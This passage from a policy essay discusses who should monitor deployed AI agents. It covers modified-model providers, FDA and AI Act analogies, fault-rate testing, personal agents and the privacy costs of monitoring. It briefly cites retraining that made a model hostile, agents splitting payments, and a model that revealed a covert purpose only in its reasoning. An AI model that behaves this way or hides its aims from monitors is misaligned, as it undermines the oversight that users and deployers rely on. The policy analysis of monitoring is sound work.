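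Cursor probably crossed the threshold. One of its employees said that Moonshot's Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2, which would mean that Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's.

The test is easy to apply if the original developer publishes its figures, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code.

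Under US medical device law, a firm's duties depend on the effect of the changes it makes. FDA rules class a firm that significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use as a "remanufacturer" with a manufacturer's duties, but not a repair shop that restores a pump to its original condition. Since 2000, the FDA has also treated hospitals that clean and reuse single-use devices as manufacturers of those devices.

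Under a similar test in the AI Act, a company that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. This approach would suit monitoring duties better than the one-third rule, though it requires somebody to test what has changed. The last company to alter the weights should take on the developer's tasks for that version, because it knows what it changed and probably has a list of its customers. It should also tell the original developer about any fault that the unmodified model shares.

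For common faults, the modifier can test whether its retraining made the problem worse. Suppose its version splits a payment in 1 of every 1,000 test runs. If the original did so at the same rate, the chance of seeing no split in 3,000 runs would be e^(−3), or about 5%. Seeing none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the retraining made the problem worse. For a fault that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 runs, the same test would take 300,000 runs.

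### Personal agents

People who use an agent to manage their email or shopping have nobody to read its logs for them. Matias and Zhang report that Meta's personal agent, Muse, quickly reached over four million users after its release in September 2026.

With a finished product like this, the developer usually still has the data. Anthropic already retained conversations on its consumer plans before the June change, and OpenAI has never offered zero retention on consumer ChatGPT plans. But there is no deployer with staff, procedures and a finance manager on call. The company that runs the product should therefore take on most of the deployer's tasks as well as its own. It can keep the record, set spending limits and hold a suspicious action until the user responds.

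The user still has to judge whether the agent did what they wanted. The product should make that easy by listing in plain words what the agent bought, deleted and sent, with a button next to each item to report a mistake. Users should not be required to report mistakes. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and US law doesn't require patients to report faulty medical devices, though the FDA accepts reports from them.

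A person who runs an open-weight agent on a home computer has even less help. The bank, email provider and shops that the agent deals with are then the firms best placed to notice a problem. Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that would let these services recognize an agent. A bank could then set a lower payment limit for the agent than for its owner.

### The privacy objection

An agent that sorts an inbox reads emails from people who never agreed to an AI developer's terms and don't know that it has read them. If every developer had to watch for misbehaviour, a few companies could end up with searchable records of how thousands of businesses work and how millions of people live. Thieves could steal those records, and courts and governments could demand them. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI limits political freedom, and they compare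 extreme forms of such scanning with proposals to scan WhatsApp messages on users' phones.

Almost all of this monitoring would fall on people whose agents had done nothing wrong. In the example of 500 deployers, the developer would process 100,000 runs for every real fault. Removing names from the runs may not protect the people in them, since Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers have studied ways to reverse the removal. Some customers can't consent to the monitoring, because the law limits who may see privileged legal advice or information that could move a share price.

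A company can also change its promises about how it will use data. Customers that had arranged zero retention with Anthropic learned in 2026 that it would store their data for 30 days if they used its newest models. Many eventually got an alternative, but Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks, which have influence that a small wholesaler lacks.

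These are good reasons not to let a developer's staff read everything, but weaker reasons against automatic monitoring that alerts the deployer, because an unmonitored agent can violate privacy too. The Medicare breach did not affect patients, mainly because the portal held none of their records. Stein and Dunlop mention arguments for limiting the monitoring of AI use to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, which would leave private conversations unmonitored.

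Keeping the logs with customers addresses much of the objection, but customers still have to trust the software that searches those logs. An update could make a program that looks for break-ins look for something else. Developers should publish the categories that their monitors search for, and customers should be able to see every signal that leaves their systems.

For personal agents, monitoring could be limited to actions such as payments, deletions, logins and messages sent to strangers. That would keep most of what people tell their agents private, but it would miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI's token-splitting model, for example, revealed its purpose only in its written reasoning.
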